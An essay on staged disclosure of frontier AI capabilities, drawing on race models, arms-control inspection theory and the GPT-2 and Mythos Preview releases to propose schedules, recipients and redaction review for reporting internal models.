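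Thieves can use details that look harmless. A small group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but a hostile government with the same access might have done so.

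### A race in which knowledge adds danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show that a race to build powerful AI can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

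If all the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. If it took more precautions than that, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Disaster is therefore most likely when the race is close. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

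If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak as well, which becomes less likely as µ grows. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
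| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but AI developers can't choose it because they constantly test their own systems. They can choose only between the last two columns, where openness can raise or lower the chance of disaster. In the third row, where enmity is low and taking risks brings an advantage, sharing information lowers that chance from 56% to 42%.

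The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the race has a single winner, that safety work always slows a team down, and that nobody can regulate the teams or broker an agreement between them. Real developers release a series of models, and some safety work makes a product better. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

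An experiment with human players supports part of the worry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' positions in the race and their rivals' behaviour influenced whether they chose unsafe development. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, players' general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict their later unsafe choices. The paper still suggests more transparency as one remedy, which makes sense if companies share information about their precautions as well as their capabilities. A company that learns it is behind may want to skip precautions, but it has less reason to if it can see that the leader is taking them.

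### When an inspection reveals too much

Inspections raise a similar difficulty, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines in agreements between states. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting side how to win a war.

The inspecting side needs monitoring to have at least some minimum chance of detecting cheating, and the inspected side will accept a chance only up to some maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The great powers were able to limit large warships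 between the world wars because they could count each other's ships through espionage, without inspections.

Outsiders can see and count many data centres, as they can warships. Models are more like cyber weapons, which Coe and Vaynman give as an example of something hard to monitor from outside. To find out what a model can do, an inspector may have to work close to the company's most valuable secrets, such as its training methods.

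Better monitoring tools can make an agreement possible. For example, a regulator might need an 80% chance of detecting an undeclared model, while a company would accept only monitoring that gives a 60% chance, because anything stronger would expose its code. If inspectors could check signed chip records without seeing the code, the company might accept monitoring that gives an 85% chance. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that if monitoring reveals only whether a side is cheating, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

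### The dangers of guessing

Rivals form beliefs about each other even when they keep secrets, and those beliefs may be wrong. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because they expected Iraq to hide the evidence. Inadequate inspections contributed to the war that began in 2003.

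An AI company can make the same mistake about a competitor. In the race model with e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because the teams in their model are never misinformed.

Secrecy may also do little to delay competitors. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, so the announcement can't have prompted that project. People can't prepare defences against a capability they haven't heard of, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

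These replies justify telling people roughly what a model can do, but they are much weaker reasons to publish how a company trained it or the details of an attack the model discovered.

### Recipient, detail and delay

Staged disclosure means releasing information in steps, to different recipients and after set delays. It gives a developer three settings to adjust.

The recipient can be a regulator, an evaluator, a group of defenders or everyone. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and 40% with 50.

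Disclosures can range from a yes-or-no answer to full test records. A company could say that a model has exceeded a stated danger threshold without giving its score or the prompts that produced it. The prompts may be the most sensitive part, because methods for bringing out a dangerous ability in one model can help people misuse others.

A delay gives the company time to fix flaws or finish its safeguards and makes the information less useful to rivals, but the information also becomes outdated for everyone else. At the recent pace of released Claude models, 22.8 AECI points a year, the best score would rise by 5.6 points during a 90-day delay.

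### A list of what to disclose

Charnock and colleagues drew up a table of questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. It covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. These are all the capability items, with the ways the paper suggests of limiting the risk or burden:

| What the developer would disclose | How it could limit the risk or burden |
|---|---|
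| How internal models relate to public ones, for example whether they belong to the same family or are fine-tuned or distilled versions | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
| Scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro | Report at each major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first |
| The share of the computing used to run models in-house that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month | Publish a general summary, or give the figures only to regulators and to outsiders bound by confidentiality |
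| Broadly, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, including any sudden jump in a field such as hacking | Publish a general description |

The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. For safety mitigations, developers would describe their safeguards, how they tried to defeat them, and how the models scored on misalignment tests. The governance questions include who can use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what the company plans to do if a model behaves in a worrying way.

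The public would get a summary, with redactions where necessary, and auditors and regulators would get the details. Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. A big jump in capability would require a full report, but if little had changed, a short confirmation that the previous report still held might be enough. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to adding a section to the documents that accompany each release, which could miss internal work unconnected with the released model. Mills reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping some future models in-house, so a report tied to a model's release might also never appear.

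The table has a gap on hidden models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the total number of internal deployments, but gave this a lower priority than questions about what the models do and how the company monitors them. That is reasonable if the main worry is how a known model might misbehave, but the number is one of the first things an auditor would need to check a claim that the disclosure is complete. Charnock and colleagues also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because the reports would leave a written record, but they acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify without access to the models.

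### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February it published a paper with test results but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in May, August and November, ending with the largest. By the end of August, two computer science graduates had published their own reproduction of the largest version, so the rest of the delay can't have prevented much misuse.

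In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before models with similar skills became widely available.

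Carlini and colleagues published test results the same day. Mythos Preview produced working attacks on flaws in Firefox 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed it twice in several hundred attempts. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test without the model, but they could examine a few flaws that developers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old one that let attackers crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic gave no details of those.

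The AI Security Institute soon gave the public a second assessment, based on its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models.

| Stage | What the developer provided | What outsiders could check | What they still couldn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and the smallest version | The smallest version's results | The larger versions' results |
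| GPT-2, May and August 2019 | The two middle versions | Whether abilities grew with size as the paper described | The largest version's results |
| GPT-2, November 2019 | The largest version | All the main results | Whether OpenAI had a stronger model |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Test results, a redacted risk report, a few fixed flaws and hashes of others | The fixed flaws | The test scores and the unfixed flaws |
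| Mythos Preview, during restricted access | The model, for selected organisations and the AI Security Institute | Those with access could run tests, and the public could read the institute's findings | The public couldn't run any tests |
| After Fable 5's release in June 2026 | A comparable model with strong safeguards | General ability | The full hacking ability |
| As deadlines for secret flaws passed | Details of more flaws | Whether each file matched its hash | How much Anthropic's staff had helped |

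OpenAI gave everyone the same version and made it stronger over time, while Anthropic kept the model the same and changed who could use it. In August 2026, Anthropic offered that model's successor, Mythos 5, to more security teams, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, it opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

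Anthropic's approach suits a model that could do serious damage, but it leaves the public more dependent on what a few organisations report. The evidence also arrives late. Anthropic acknowledged that published flaws lag behind what the newest models can do, because the software industry usually waits about 90 days before publishing a flaw. Both companies gave evidence that the model they had announced could do at least what they claimed, but neither could show through a staged release that it had no stronger model.

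### A sample schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, not an existing rule. It covers a hypothetical model that is 6 AECI points ahead of the company's best public model and much better at hacking. Day 0 is the day staff begin using the model for research, coding or other work that affects the company's AI development.

| Day | Recipient | What they learn | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
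| 0 | Regulator | That the model exists, its training compute, first scores and planned uses, with a signed list of all internal models | A lower bound and a completeness claim, both unchecked |
| 0 | Evaluator | The same notice, with access to the model and to company records | The same claims, which the evaluator can start checking |
| 0 | Public | A hash of the notice | None yet, but the company can't rewrite the notice later |
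| 30 | Regulator | The evaluator's first results, including any skill that calls for urgent defences | A lower bound that an outsider has confirmed |
| 30 | Evaluator | Its own test results, and records of which models staff use | A tentative upper bound for the declared models |
| 30 | Public | That the company has a model well ahead of its public ones, and in which broad fields | A lower bound in general terms |
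| 90 | Regulator | A full report on how the model and its uses have changed | A claim about pace, and an updated completeness claim |
| 90 | Evaluator | An updated list of models, and an account of what the company's chips did | A partial check of completeness |
| 90 | Public | A range of scores, the original notice with redactions marked, and the evaluator's summary of what it could and couldn't see | A lower bound with an outside attestation, and a claim about pace |

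The company could publish a hash every two weeks, whether or not it had anything new to report, so that rivals couldn't tell from the hash alone that a new model existed. It could also hash each part of the notice separately, which would let it reveal the scores on day 90 while keeping the training details secret.

Under this schedule, a regulator would have heard about Mythos Preview by late February 2026, about six weeks before its announcement. The public would have received the general notice in late March and the fuller report in late May, shortly before Fable 5's release. The schedule would also cover a model that the developer doesn't plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the deadlines are counted from the start of internal use.

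The day-30 public notice is the most debatable step. It would warn voters and software makers, but it would also reveal to every competitor that the company had moved ahead. If the evaluator found that the model could break into widely used software, the regulator might reasonably tell the software's makers at once and delay the public notice until they had fixed the worst flaws.

### Who decides, and when a delay ends

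For now, Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will decide what to publish and what to share privately. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the redacted risk report on Mythos Preview, leaves out text that might help people misuse AI, or that might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This review is a check on Anthropic if the reviewers can publish their objections, as METR could with Anthropic's later redactions. But Anthropic still decides whether the public benefit outweighs its own commercial interest.

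A government could decide instead, but it may be no more open. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the unpublished US rules for reviewing frontier models, but that open-source developers mostly had not. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the rules published. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group ARI that would show the US government more about how companies use AI to build new models. A regulator with that information would also need published rules on what it must pass on to the public.

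A sensible process would have the company propose each redaction with a reason, the evaluator say publicly whether it agrees, and a regulator settle disputes. The company knows best which details would help a rival, but it shouldn't make the final decision on whether to withhold details that would merely embarrass it.

Delays need an end date as well. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined Anthropic's public list of secret flaws nearly three weeks after its launch. In its policy, Anthropic had promised to publish details after 90 days or once a fix was out, whichever came first. Ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline undisclosed, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Elsewhere, the policy described a 45-day wait after a fix, and it also allowed 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. Each exception may be sensible, but together they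 make it hard for outsiders to tell when Anthropic is late. By November, Anthropic had published details of dozens of flaws.

The list makes delays visible because even withdrawn entries stay on it. When some totals fell in November, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explained that the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. A list of sealed notices about internal models could work the same way, with a publication date beside each entry.

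Publication should then be automatic unless someone outside the company approves an extension. Even that can fail if approval becomes routine. If companies always asked for another 90 days and a regulator granted 80% of requests, about 41% of the notices (0.8^4) would still be secret a year after day 0. Allowing at most two extensions would make every notice public within 270 days.

Some details, such as instructions for making a weapon, should never be made public. The company can still say publicly that it removed them, give the general reason, and name the outsider who read the full text and agreed with the removal.
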